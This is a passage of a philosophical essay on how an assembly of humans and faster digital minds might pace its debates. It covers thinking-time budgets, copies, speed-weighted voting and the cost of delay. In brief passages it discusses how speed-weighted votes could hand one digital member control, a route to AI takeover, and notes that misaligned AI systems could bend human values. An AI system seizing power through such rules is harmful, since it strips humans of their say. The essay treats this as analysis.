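The chess clock is a familiar model for time budgets. Each player has a separate timer that runs only during their turn. A common tournament setting gives each player 90 minutes for the first 40 moves and 30 minutes for the rest of the game, plus 30 seconds for every move. A player who moves in 20 seconds adds the other ten to their remaining time. Some events instead delay the timer's start by a few seconds each turn, and players can't save any unused part of the delay.

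No author appears to have adapted the chess clock to minds of unequal speed. The clock would have to run faster for faster minds, counting 1,000 seconds for every calendar second at *k* = 1000, and it would have to run whenever a member thinks about the question. Chess players can think during their opponent's turn without using their own time. This is fair enough when both think at a human pace, but an uncounted hour gives a mind at *k* = 1000 about 42 days of thought. Chess had a similar problem when long games stopped overnight and both players, with any helpers they had, analysed the position until morning. Organizers largely gave up the practice in the 1990s, when computers had made the overnight analysis too strong.

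If a member runs at speed *k*₁ for a calendar time *t*₁, then at *k*₂ for *t*₂, and so on, a budget of *B* subjective hours requires that

*k*₁ × *t*₁ + *k*₂ × *t*₂ + … ≤ *B*

If *B* = 100 hours for the whole ten-week debate, the assembly could release all of it at the start, or release 50 hours at the start and five more in each of the ten rounds.

| Speed | Calendar time to use all 100 hours | Initial 50 hours | Five-hour increment |
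|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 100 hours (12.5 eight-hour days) | 50 hours | 5 hours |
| *k* = 10 | 10 hours | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| *k* = 1000 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |

All three members get the same amount of thought, and the fast ones may spend the rest of the ten weeks as they like. But the fast members can start thinking later. The member at *k* = 1000 can wait until the last six minutes of the debate, read everything published by then, and spend all 100 hours on the final state of the argument. The human has to start two and a half working weeks before the end and will miss whatever arrives late. Increments reduce this advantage, because members receive half of their allowance only when the debate reaches the relevant round. They also protect a member who uses a lot of time at the start and then meets a new objection in round eight.

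Increments work only with a rule for unused time. If unused hours carry over without limit, a fast member can save nearly everything for the end. If they lapse at once, members have a reason to use them even when they have nothing to think about. A reasonable compromise would be to let members carry over one or two rounds' worth. Members should not be able to give or sell hours to each other, since a rich member could then buy up the assembly's thinking time much as it could have bought faster hardware.

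A hundred hours would be too few for the assembly in the previous section. Its 240 members could publish 480,000 words per round, which take 32 hours to read, so reading alone would use up the budget early in the fourth round. Exempting reading from the budget would not help much, because a mind can do a great deal of thinking while it rereads a page. A realistic rule would set the budget and the word limit together. If the budget allowed five hours of reading per round, a human could read 75,000 words, so the limit would be about 310 words per member.

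Human thinking is also impossible to meter. People think about a question while cooking or walking, and nobody could tell when they had reached 100 hours. The assembly could avoid the problem by setting the budget at the most a human could use, about 1,120 waking hours in ten weeks, and applying it only to digital members. A digital member at *k* = 1000 could use up those hours in 67 minutes. This budget would favour digital members, since few humans would think about one question all day, but it would still remove more than 99.9% of the gap in thinking time.

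### What the meter would count

Subjective hours are a natural unit for brain emulations, because the original brain defines *k* = 1. Other digital minds have no such reference. Bostrom and Shulman's formula for subjective time applies to two runs of the same program, so it does not establish how an hour of one program compares with an hour of a different one.

The speed of OpenAI's mathematics agents illustrates how uncertain *k* is. They averaged about 40 word fragments a second, or roughly 30 words. That gives *k* ≈ 7 compared with a person reading 250 words a minute, *k* ≈ 12 compared with speech at 150 words a minute, and *k* ≈ 2,600 compared with a careful writer who finishes 1,000 words a day. A budget of 100 subjective hours would last such an agent about 14 hours by the first measure and a little over two minutes by the last.

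Computing steps are easier to define, and a meter on the hardware could count them if the members trusted it. But the same number of steps does not give every mind the same amount of thought. An emulation that simulates a whole brain cell by cell may need far more steps to reach a conclusion than an AI designed for efficiency. A single mind can also change how many steps its thinking takes. Egan's Copies save computing power by entering a "Bunker", where the software stops simulating their bodies and reduces their brains to a simpler network. Under a budget of steps, a Copy that gave up its body for ten weeks would get more thinking done than one that kept it.

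Words of written reasoning are the easiest unit for humans to inspect. Many current AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers have been able to cap its length in some of them. But word count is an incomplete measure of thought, because a model does some of its work inside the network before each word appears and could learn to write in a dense shorthand, and an emulation doesn't have to write anything down.

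None of these units fits every kind of mind. An assembly could use subjective hours for emulations and steps for other AIs. It could then use trial questions to set each AI design's budget at about the number of steps the design needs to match 100 hours of human work. Members could dispute this calibration, since a member that did badly on the trials would receive a larger budget.

### Budgets for copies and for persons

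If every copy received its own 100 hours, a mind could multiply its allowance by running many copies at once or in sequence. In a sequence, the mind uses up its 100 hours and then makes a copy, which remembers all of that thinking and starts with a fresh allowance. Ten copies in succession would give 1,000 hours of continuous thought, which takes one calendar hour at *k* = 1000. Such a chain completely defeats the purpose of the budget, because it has the depth of a single long-lived mind as well as the extra hours.

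The remedy is to copy the clock along with the mind and divide the remaining time among the copies. A mind with 40 hours left could think alone for 40 hours or send out 40 copies for an hour each. One-hour shares would suit the way Hanson expects emulations to work. He expects most of their labour to come from "spurs", copies that a mind makes for a short task and then retires or ends, and many of these tasks to take about a subjective hour.

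Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for shared allowances. They suggest that related instances of an AI may have collective rights and responsibilities, just as a person today answers for what they did years ago. But sharing becomes absurd when the group is very large. Hanson imagines "clans" of all the copies of one original human. If each clan shared 100 hours, a clan of a million would have about a third of a second per member. Copies also grow apart. In *Permutation City*, one Copy and the man he came from become different people with different goals within days of the Copy's first waking.

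A cut-off date would handle most cases. Copies made after the assembly announced the question would share their original's allowance, and older copies would have their own. Members would then have a reason to copy themselves just before an announcement, so the cut-off would have to fall some time before it. Bostrom and Shulman also accept that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass-replication, even if those copies had the same moral status as anyone else.

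### Freedom of thought

Unlike limits on speech, which restrict what members do to each other, a throttle or a budget restricts what happens inside one mind. Human rights law protects thought more strictly than its expression. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to restrict how people manifest their beliefs in some circumstances, but not to restrict thought itself. An assembly that slowed a person's thinking to make its debates fairer would be using a power that no human parliament has had.

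Bostrom and Shulman include freedom of thought, along with freedom of speech and reproduction, among the rights that need adapting for AIs with superhuman capabilities. They worry specifically that an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, or violate someone's privacy merely by working out their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. These worries are narrower than a concern for fairness in debate, because they involve thinking that is itself a wrong to somebody. Preparing an excellent argument doesn't wrong anyone, at least until the author uses it.

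Their comparison with campaign finance law is closer, since that law does aim at unequal influence. But it limits only what a billionaire may spend on a campaign. The equivalent for a fast mind would limit only its thinking about the assembly's question, which is what a budget does. A common clock also slows the member's work, friendships and private life, and over ten weeks a mind at *k* = 1000 would lose nearly 192 years of subjective time. The freedom-of-thought objection is therefore much stronger against throttling than against budgets.

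Enforcement complicates this result. To count only a mind's thinking about the question against its budget, an inspector has to know what the mind is thinking about. Under a common clock, the inspector needs to know only how fast the hardware runs. The assembly would have to either slow all of a member's thoughts or monitor them.

A sealed workspace could avoid both. Each fast member would send one copy of itself into a closed machine. The copy would read the record, use up its 100 hours and write the member's contributions, with no contact with the original until the debate ended. The meter would only need to measure the machine's running time, not what happened inside it. The original could live at any speed and think about whatever it liked, including the question, because none of its new ideas could reach the copy.

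That arrangement shifts the burden onto the copy. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting part of their lives rather than as death. Egan's character Peer, however, is dizzy with fear when he is about to run a second version of himself for the first time. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without it, but that consent is not always enough, because a developer can build a mind to agree. An assembly that required sealed copies would give developers a reason to build members that did not mind being sealed.

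## The case for leaving speed unequal

The rules described so far treat a fast mind's extra thinking as an unfair advantage, but it can also help the assembly. A member that can do 19 years of thinking about a question in a week may find a flaw in a proposal that everyone else would miss before the vote. Throttling that member, or giving it a small budget of thinking time, could leave the flaw in place. Other arguments for leaving speed alone are that fast minds have a claim to more influence, and that an assembly can protect slow people without slowing anyone else down.

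### Everything worth saying

Meiklejohn (1948), in *Free Speech*, took the traditional American town meeting as his model of free discussion. Residents gather to discuss matters such as roads and schools, and then vote. A moderator decides who may speak, keeps them to the question and can throw out anyone who persists in breaking the rules. Because the purpose is a wise vote, "the minds of the hearers" matter most. Voters need to know all the relevant facts and interests, but it doesn't matter who presents them as long as "everything worth saying shall be said". If twenty like-minded citizens form a party and one of them reads out their argument, the other nineteen have no right to read it again.

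Meiklejohn had only human speakers in mind, but his view implies that speed and copying should be treated very differently. If a thousand copies of a mind present the same argument, a moderator can refuse 999 of them. A fast mind that has found a thousand different considerations has a thousand things worth saying, and everyone gains from hearing them, including those who vote the other way. On this view, equal turns have no value in themselves. A human voter is better off hearing a decisive objection from a fast mind than having an equal share of a debate in which nobody thought of it.

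Meiklejohn mainly feared that officials would keep voters from hearing unwelcome opinions. A limit on thinking time can also keep voters from hearing an important objection, if time runs out just before a member finds it. This loss is harder to notice than censorship, because nobody has thought of the objection and so nobody can complain that it went unheard.

The best reply is that listeners have limited attention. Meiklejohn himself asked for a full presentation only "so far as time allows". Suppose the human members can read 240 texts in a round. Fast members have 10,000 different arguments for one proposal, and human members have 20 for another. If the chair published 240 arguments at random each round, the human side would get about one text every two rounds. Even if every argument deserved a hearing, the voters would learn almost nothing about the second proposal.

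Meiklejohn's own solution was to have the meeting give each point of view a fixed share of the time. With equal shares, the human side could present all 20 of its arguments and the fast members would pick their best 120. This limits speaking, and it works better if the fast members have plenty of time to choose. His argument is therefore a strong objection to limits on thinking but a very weak one to caps on speaking.

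Leaving speed unequal also works better when fast minds search for arguments on every side. An advocate with 19 years to prepare will mostly look for support for its own proposal. If all the fast members favour that proposal, its weaknesses may get no more scrutiny than humans can give them in a week. An assembly could require fast members to publish the best objections they have found to their own view, but it would have trouble telling whether they had tried to find any.

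In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey offer a test for when unequal influence of this kind is acceptable. They accept that some people will sway a debate more than others by giving better reasons. If voters accept publicly stated reasons after rational reflection, the influence becomes the voters' own. Influence that comes from charisma, manipulative skill, threats or bribes fails the test. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they have no way to put this distinction into practice. Fast minds would make the distinction harder to draw, because the same years of preparation can improve both an argument's reasoning and its persuasive wording.

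### More subjective life, more say

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's main proposal is that each person's formal power over a decision, such as votes, should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. On this view, equal votes are right only when a decision affects everyone about equally. They reject John Stuart Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated, because knowing more gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. So a fast mind could not claim extra votes for having thought longer about a question, but it might claim them for having more at stake. For example, a law in force for four years governs four years of a human's life and 4,000 subjective years of a life at *k* = 1000.

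In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion of democracy among emulations, one participant asks whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should get ten times the voting power, since a four-year term would last 40 subjective years for it. *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods*, another forum discussion, calls this rule "One subjective year, one vote", but lists it as a way for copies of a single mind to combine their predictions, which is a question of accuracy rather than fairness between persons.

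The closest developed argument is about age. In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, Angell argues that votes should gradually lose weight as voters grow older. Angell starts from the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and adds that the time a person will spend exposed to a decision's effects is usually a good proxy for how strongly it affects them. The case is conditional on accepting that principle or its main rival, which gives a say to everyone subject to a decision. If exposure is measured in subjective years instead of calendar years, the same reasoning gives fast minds heavier votes.

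Gosseries (2022), in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?*, examines two arguments for age-weighting and finds neither conclusive. Extending the case from age to speed adds further problems. A voter with 60 years left would have six times the weight of one with ten years left, which is a small ratio compared with a thousand to one. Everyone who lives long enough also has a heavier vote when young and a lighter one when old, so the inequality largely evens out over a lifetime, whereas a biological human never becomes fast.

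In an assembly of 239 humans and one member at *k* = 1000, allocating votes in proportion to speed would give the fast member 1,000 of the 1,239 votes, or 81%. Even at *k* = 240, it could outvote all the humans combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Speed-weighted voting is a clear example, since this assembly's own rules would give one member control from the first vote.

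Hanson's judgement that speed-weighted voting is feasible makes more sense in a world made up mostly of ems. The rule has one advantage there over one vote per em, because nobody can gain votes by copying. A mind at *k* = 1000 has as many votes as a thousand copies of it at human speed, and costs about as much to run. The monitoring would have to be intrusive, as Hanson expects, because ems can easily change speed. If officials measured speed only on election day, an em could rent fast hardware for an hour, so officials would need records for the whole period between elections. Bostrom and Shulman describe a less invasive inspection, in which a digital inspector with full access to a machine reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memories of the visit. A similar inspector could report only the em's speed.

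Monitoring would not answer the objection in *Ideas wanted* that the rule roughly means more power for the rich if ems can buy speed. The response there is that speed probably isn't the cheapest way to buy political influence, so buying it would change little. Hanson's cost estimate makes that response doubtful. If cost is proportional to speed, ten times the hardware budget buys ten times the votes. The buyer also gets ten times as much working time, which may pay for the hardware, so the votes could cost almost nothing extra. Advertising, by contrast, wins votes only if it persuades people. Heavier votes would also add to the higher status that Hanson expects faster ems to have.

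A defender of the rule could drop speed as the measure and weigh stakes directly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a theorem about such votes. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) be how well person *i*'s interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a concave function, which means that a gain never counts for more when it goes to someone better off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, person *i* gets the weight

|*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|

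If everyone votes in their own interest, the winner is the option with the larger total of *f*(*I*) over all voters. The method also prevents the circular results that ordinary majorities can produce, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The theorem can show how much depends on the choice of *f*, although it is not about speed. Suppose that *I* is a person's total subjective years, that a human and a member at *k* = 1000 each live for 80 calendar years, and that one option would shorten each of their lives by 0.4 calendar years. The human's total would fall from 80 to 79.6 and the fast member's from 80,000 to 79,600.

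| *f*(*I*) | Priority for the worse off | Weight of the fast member's vote against the human's |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | None | 1,000 to 1 |
| log *I* | Moderate | 1 to 1 |
| −1/*I* | Strong | 1 to 1,000 |

In the middle row, speed cancels out because each mind loses the same half a percent of a life. Someone can therefore accept that those with more at stake should have more power and still deny that fast minds should have more. Whether they should depends on how much another year matters to someone who already has 80,000.

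Subjective years are also a crude measure of stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define interests by how well a life goes, and work out the weights separately for each pair of options. A mind that lives in a data centre may have no stake in the route of a local road, even if the road lasts for many of its subjective years. Supporters of weighted votes also disagree about what to measure. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and prefer one derived from the value of personal autonomy.

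*Ideas wanted* also contains a simpler alternative for copies, in which a mind that copies itself splits its vote with the copy, so the total stays the same. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) explains why dividing a single allowance can be harsh. If an AI divides into a thousand duplicates and some want to keep living separately, a thousandth of a share leaves them poor and underrepresented, or pushes them to merge back into one mind, which might resemble a death sentence. Speeding up creates no new individual who needs a vote, so keeping the total fixed is easier to defend for speed than for copies.

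### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way for people to think slowly without losing out. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes business, political campaigns, advertising and war. He expects AI to make competition faster and more complex, and fears that people will end up with whatever values help them win. He suggests "decoupling" the two. AI systems would earn money and provide security on people's behalf while the people deliberate at a comfortable pace. Once people know what they want, they would tell their AI systems how to use the influence those systems have built up. Another option is to pause competition until everyone has finished thinking, but a pause would have to stop any economic development that could give someone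 an advantage later, as well as war.

Suppose Alice owns 1% of an economy that doubles every month, which is slightly slower than the growth Hanson forecasts for ems. If her property doesn't grow for a year while she thinks about ethics, everyone else's grows 4,096-fold, and her share falls to about one part in 400,000. If her AI system instead invests her property as well as everyone else's systems invest theirs, she still owns 1% at the end of the year, and nobody has had to slow down for her.

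Property would also need protection from violence and seizure. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they historically have in human time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At *k* = 1000, an 80-year life would span 80,000 subjective years of digital politics. Christiano's best guess, held with little confidence, is that parties would make agreements at high speed before the slow deliberation finished, so people who deliberated for years or decades would not lose much competitively. Slow people would presumably need fast advocates to negotiate these agreements for them.

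Alice and Bob both have reason to promise each other respect while nobody knows who will come out ahead. If they talk slowly and competition moves fast, one of them may become far more powerful before they agree on anything, and will then have less reason to make the promise. Christiano suggests that they make a minimal agreement early. Each could avoid learning the result of the competition until they reach a fuller agreement, or they could later divide resources according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. A mixed assembly could similarly settle a few protections quickly and debate the larger moral questions slowly.

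Decoupling works best when each party can decide separately what to do with its own share. A fast member could then finish deliberating in an afternoon and a human in 20 years, with no need for a common pace. But some decisions, such as whether to allow mass copying of minds, bind everyone. On those questions the fast members must either wait for the humans or go ahead without them, so the assembly still has to choose a pacing rule.

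Christiano also concedes that persuasion does not fit neatly on either side of his distinction. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but when they talk, each can filter the facts or play on the other's fears. This gives both a reason to race ahead and become smarter so that they can manipulate the other more effectively. Christiano offers two imperfect solutions. They could deliberate apart for a long time, though they might find it hard to trust each other when they met again. Or they could agree not to race ahead and not to use certain kinds of manipulation. Because agreeing not to race ahead limits speed, the main alternative to pacing rules would itself include a pacing rule to deal with persuasion.

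Wei Dai, a longtime writer on LessWrong, doubts that deliberation would stay healthy without competition. He suggests that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like clothing fashions, since people hold beliefs partly as signals to each other. Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily waste more than half of the future's potential value.

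Christiano accepts part of this. He describes competition as a sanity check. A community with badly flawed thinking normally loses ground to others, but decoupling would let it keep its resources. Still, he sees little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. He guesses that about 10% of the potential value would be lost to easily avoidable failures and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid, and that competition might prevent perhaps half of the first loss and little of the second. To keep some of the discipline, he suggests safer kinds of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. Both men's figures are guesses, and the history Dai appeals to could support either man, since competition has spread bad ideas as well as good ones.

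Dai's worry is more serious for fast minds than for humans. If standards drift with the amount of thinking and talking a group does, a group at *k* = 1000 that withdraws for one calendar year goes through a thousand years of drift. Its members might return with better ideas or with a shared delusion, and humans would have trouble telling which. Regular contact with slower outsiders would be a partial check, as Dai's rival societies were, and synchronized rounds would provide that contact at fixed intervals.

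### Thinking alike

Rounds may also do harm if members who read the same texts at the same time begin to think alike. Rao (2016), in *Premature Synchronization is the Root of All Evil*, argues that crowds are wise when their members have different private knowledge, and that synchronization and imitation turn them mad. Different kinds of work also produce useful information at different rates, so a common timetable suits some kinds poorly. Rao would reserve tight synchronization for the rare occasions that need concentrated effort, and otherwise rely on loose coordination among people who trust each other. Rao's examples come from war games and office management, where the aim is effective action, so they provide little direct evidence about moral debate.

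*Democracy and rationality* describes a result in voting theory that makes the worry more precise. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, only one of them correct. If every voter has a better-than-even chance of picking the correct answer, and one voter's mistakes don't depend on another's, then the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to pick it. With 105 independent members who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If the same members fall into five equal blocs that each think as one, the figure drops to 59%. If they all follow a single leader, it is 55%, the same as for one member deciding alone.

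Pacing rules differ in how much they reduce members' independence. Sealed texts protect it in the opening round, but it is at risk later, when every member has spent the same four days reading the same record. To limit this, an assembly could hold an early vote before publishing anything, or give groups different parts of the record to read. Budgets of subjective time raise little difficulty, since members may use their hours whenever they like. Rao's objection applies most strongly to a common clock, which gives every member the same tempo and leaves no one free to follow an idea at its natural pace.

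Leaving speed unequal can destroy independence too. If one member regularly publishes a thorough analysis before anyone else has formed a view, the others may adopt it, turning the assembly into a single bloc led by that member.

### What each argument must assume

Meiklejohn's argument rules out limits on thinking only if fast minds will look for objections on every side and voters will hear the important ones. It would rule out caps on speech as well only if readers had unlimited time, or if all sides trusted the way of choosing what they read.

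The argument from stakes works only if a subjective year counts the same no matter how many a mind already has, and if officials can measure speed reliably. Even if both are true, the argument supports giving fast minds heavier votes rather than more speaking time, so an assembly could accept it in full and still hold sealed rounds with equal caps.

For decoupling to work, AI systems must reliably serve the people they represent, agreements must stay in force while competition speeds up, and there must be few decisions that everyone has to make together. If the AI systems are misaligned, Christiano expects human values to drift towards whatever the most capable systems pursue, which is the opposite of decoupling.

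The argument from independence has to assume that members would form their own views without a timetable. That is plausible when their speeds are similar, but much less plausible when one of them can publish 19 years of work at the end of the first week.

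## What waiting costs

Any pacing rule makes fast members wait, which can harm an assembly in three ways. Computing hardware may sit idle, members may run out of time before they find an important argument, and the decision may come at a later date. A rule can cause some of these problems without the others. A sealed weekly round delays the decision but lets fast members think all week, so it doesn't have to leave hardware idle or make members miss important arguments. A limit of 100 subjective hours for digital members may make them miss important arguments without delaying the decision, since a member at *k* = 1000 can use up the hours in six minutes.

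### Idle hardware

Suppose that a human and a fast member each get *B* hours of subjective time in a round, and that the round closes when the slower of them has finished. The human needs *B* calendar hours and the fast member needs *B*/*k*. The share of the round in which the fast member has nothing to do is therefore

(*B* − *B*/*k*) / *B* = 1 − 1/*k*

That is 90% at *k* = 10 and 99.9% at *k* = 1000.

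The formula overstates the waste because it measures the mind's time, and the hardware can be used for something else while the mind waits. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson estimates, a mind slowed from *k* = 1000 to *k* = 1 needs only a thousandth of its former processing power, and the rest could run 999 other minds at human speed. The assembly still loses some of one member's thinking.

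Slowing a mind to human pace still leaves the cost of storing it. If storage makes up 1% of the cost of running the mind at full speed, slowing it saves 98.9% of that cost, instead of the 99.9% it would save if storage were free. Very short waits may not save enough to cover the cost of switching hardware, and owners need to find a buyer for the spare capacity. A fixed timetable would help because owners could sell the idle hours in advance.

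### Arguments nobody makes

How much lost thinking time matters depends on how much a mind would have found with it. Current AI models give some evidence about how much extra thinking helps. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which models benefit from more computing per task. Some models improve only up to the largest amount they used per task in training, so a model trained with at most 100,000 word fragments of reasoning per task would gain nothing from going on to write a million. Others keep improving well past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks AI companies began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

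The assembly loses no arguments by setting the budget of a member of the first kind at that member's ceiling, while any budget for a member of the second kind might cut off something valuable. But Tillman expects ceilings to be higher where a system can easily recognize small steps forward, as in mathematics or computer security. A moral debate has no agreed measure of partial progress, so an extra 19 years of thought may add less to it than to a proof.

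A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that every step of reasoning may contain a mistake, so a long chain needs checking against the world. If each step were 99.9% reliable and nobody checked them, a chain of 1,000 steps would be sound only 37% of the time. That figure is too pessimistic for a fast mind, which can spend some of its time rechecking, though it can't easily correct an error it repeats each time. *For A Deep Reflection* itself takes a more hopeful view, and suggests that reflection with AI help might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. If so, holding every mind to human pace would greatly delay that progress.

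An assembly could test whether its deliberation budget is large enough. After a vote, it could give a few members ten times the usual budget and see whether they find an objection that would have changed the result. If they rarely do, the usual budget is large enough.

### Waiting for the last answer

Calendar delay depends partly on how a round closes. An assembly that waits for everyone is at the mercy of its stragglers, the participants whose late answers hold up the round. Suppose that 100 members answer independently and that their answer times follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers come early and a few come very late. While *m* members have yet to answer, the next answer takes on average 1/*m* of the average answer time. The expected wait for all 100, as a multiple of that average, is

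1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1/1 ≈ 5.2

Stopping after 90 answers removes the last ten terms, from 1/10 to 1/1, and leaves a wait of about 2.3 times the average answer time. So the last ten members account for more than half of the full wait, and the last one alone adds as much time as an average answer takes.

Closing a round at a quorum of 90 shortens the wait but leaves out the ten slowest members. If everyone works at the same average pace, those ten vary by chance, and each member misses about one round in ten. A member who takes twice as long as the others on average, perhaps because they work in a second language or care for children, misses nearly one in three. The effect is far stronger with digital members. The table compares an assembly of 100 humans who take two days on average with one in which 90 members run at *k* = 1000 and take about three minutes.

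| The round closes after | 100 humans | 10 humans and 90 fast members |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |
| Any 90 answers | 4.5 days, without ten members chosen by chance | 15 minutes, almost always without any of the humans |
| 90% of each group | 4.5 days, as above | 3.9 days, without one human and nine fast members |

The chance that even one of the ten humans will answer within those 15 minutes is only about 5%. A simple quorum would exclude the humans round after round, even though no rule mentions them. Separate quorums for fast and slow members keep most of the humans in, but save only two days. Letting late texts into the next round would reduce the harm further, since the group would still consider them.

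The saving also depends on how answer times are distributed. If they were spread evenly between zero and twice the average, waiting for all 100 people would take 1.98 times the average and waiting for 90 would take 1.78. Cutting off ten people would then save only a tenth of the time, which is a much worse trade. An assembly should look at its own record of answer times before it adopts a quorum.

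Shorter deadlines don't always produce faster decisions. *Time to Decide*, a preliminary paper by Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2011), models a group whose members want the same outcome but must each spend effort to find information. With no deadline, or a distant one, members who have found nothing leave the searching to others. When a deadline is close, members who have found something withhold it so that the others will keep looking. A shorter deadline can therefore increase the expected time to a decision. Sealed rounds would limit this problem only if members had to submit what they had found.

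### What delay costs a civilization

The long reflection could last much longer than a slow round. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space later. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, and that each could power 10⁴² computing operations per second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, a century's delay loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Even if only biological humans are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss exceeds ten trillion potential lives per second.

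Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades removes only a tiny part of what a civilization could achieve, whereas extinction removes all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that estimate, each year of delay loses less than one part in a billion of the achievable value.

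Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the annual loss of reachable galaxies at about one part in five billion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that the expansion of space carries about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, while some 20 billion remain reachable. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of these, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what the civilization does afterward, by one part in five billion. The calculation assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

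Christiano, in a comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, guesses that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the value, but he doesn't show how he got this number. The three estimates are closer than they look, because Bostrom's enormous totals and Ord's tiny fraction both describe small losses from something very large. They still differ because Ord counts only galaxies that become unreachable, while Bostrom counts resources that go unused during the delay. On Ord's figure, the ten-week debate would lose about one part in 26 billion, and MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection about one part in 500,000.

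Waiting looks much worse to someone who cares mainly about people already alive. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the population. If the assembly's debate delayed by a year a technology that would have saved them all, the share of existing people lost would be nearly 40 million times larger than Ord's share. Bostrom recognized in his 2003 paper that on such a "person-affecting" view, speed has to be weighed against safety, because people may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

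In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this view by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His models suggest that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In a note on the paper's forum version, he warns that it leaves out the impersonal aim of minimizing existential risk, and that a final judgement would have to include such factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom weighs, and he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65. So the person-affecting view favours haste only if the risk of rushing is low enough compared with the risk of dying while waiting.

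Even in Bostrom's models, the best strategy under many assumptions is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A mixed assembly could meet during that pause, when fast minds could help and the irreversible step would still lie ahead. Debating most questions would not delay life-saving technology. For example, a debate on how many copies a mind may make of itself delays only the rules on copying, and an assembly can keep temporary limits in force until it decides.

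People disagree about how long the pause would need to be. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that MacAskill once suggested it might last a million years, and has the impression that thinkers in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months. Torges accepts that AI can speed up learning, but argues that people change what they value only at a human pace. If he is right, the human members need some of the calendar delay to change their minds, and faster colleagues can't shorten that part. By Ord's figures, such a wait would lose almost nothing, but someone who expects to die during it will judge the loss differently.

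### Rivals and urgent dangers

These estimates assume that nobody else exploits the delay. Christiano expects speed to matter early on if nearby stars belong to whoever reaches them first, although he also expects humanity to move away from that rule before settling space. Under that rule, a group that stops to deliberate may lose the stars to a rival that keeps going. The civilization as a whole loses almost nothing, since someone still settles them, but the group that waited may lose nearly everything it hoped to control. Decoupling would reduce this loss by letting AI systems compete on the group's behalf while it deliberates.

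A group with a large lead also loses less by waiting. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Forethought, 2026), Avi Parrack argues that the United States can pace its frontier AI work and keep its lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a few months of progress. A group with nine times its rival's computing power could leave eight-ninths unused and still match it. But if the group slowed all its minds from *k* = 1000 to *k* = 1, a rival with a ninth of its hardware would do about 111 times as much thinking. A budget that covers only the assembly's question avoids most of this danger.

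The group also needs to know what its rival is doing. *Racing to Ruin* presents an economic model of when firms stop developing a dangerous technology. Even if every firm immediately sees when a rival stops, the leading firm never stops earlier than a monopolist would. The model then adds a random lag before a firm notices its rival's decision. For fast minds, even a short lag matters, because a rival could do years of secret work within days.

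Urgent danger can make waiting far more harmful, even without a rival. In his book, Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, which averages about 0.18% a year. If waiting meant living with that risk for another year, the expected loss would be roughly nine million times as large as the loss of galaxies over the same year. This is why MacAskill and Ord place the long reflection after humanity has made itself safe. Before that point, the length of a debate should depend on whether the danger grows or shrinks while it continues. For example, another year of debate is worthwhile if a 2% risk is halved during that year, but not if nobody is working to reduce the risk.

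In an emergency, an assembly could let a small group of fast and human members act at once, but only with measures the assembly can reverse. Each measure would expire after a week unless the full membership approved it. When the only effective response is irreversible, the assembly still has to choose between acting without most of its members and accepting the risk of delay.

### Several questions at once

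A fast member could use its idle time on the assembly's other business. If it works on *q* questions in a round, giving each as much subjective time as a human gives to one, its idle share falls from 1 − 1/*k* to

1 − *q*/*k*

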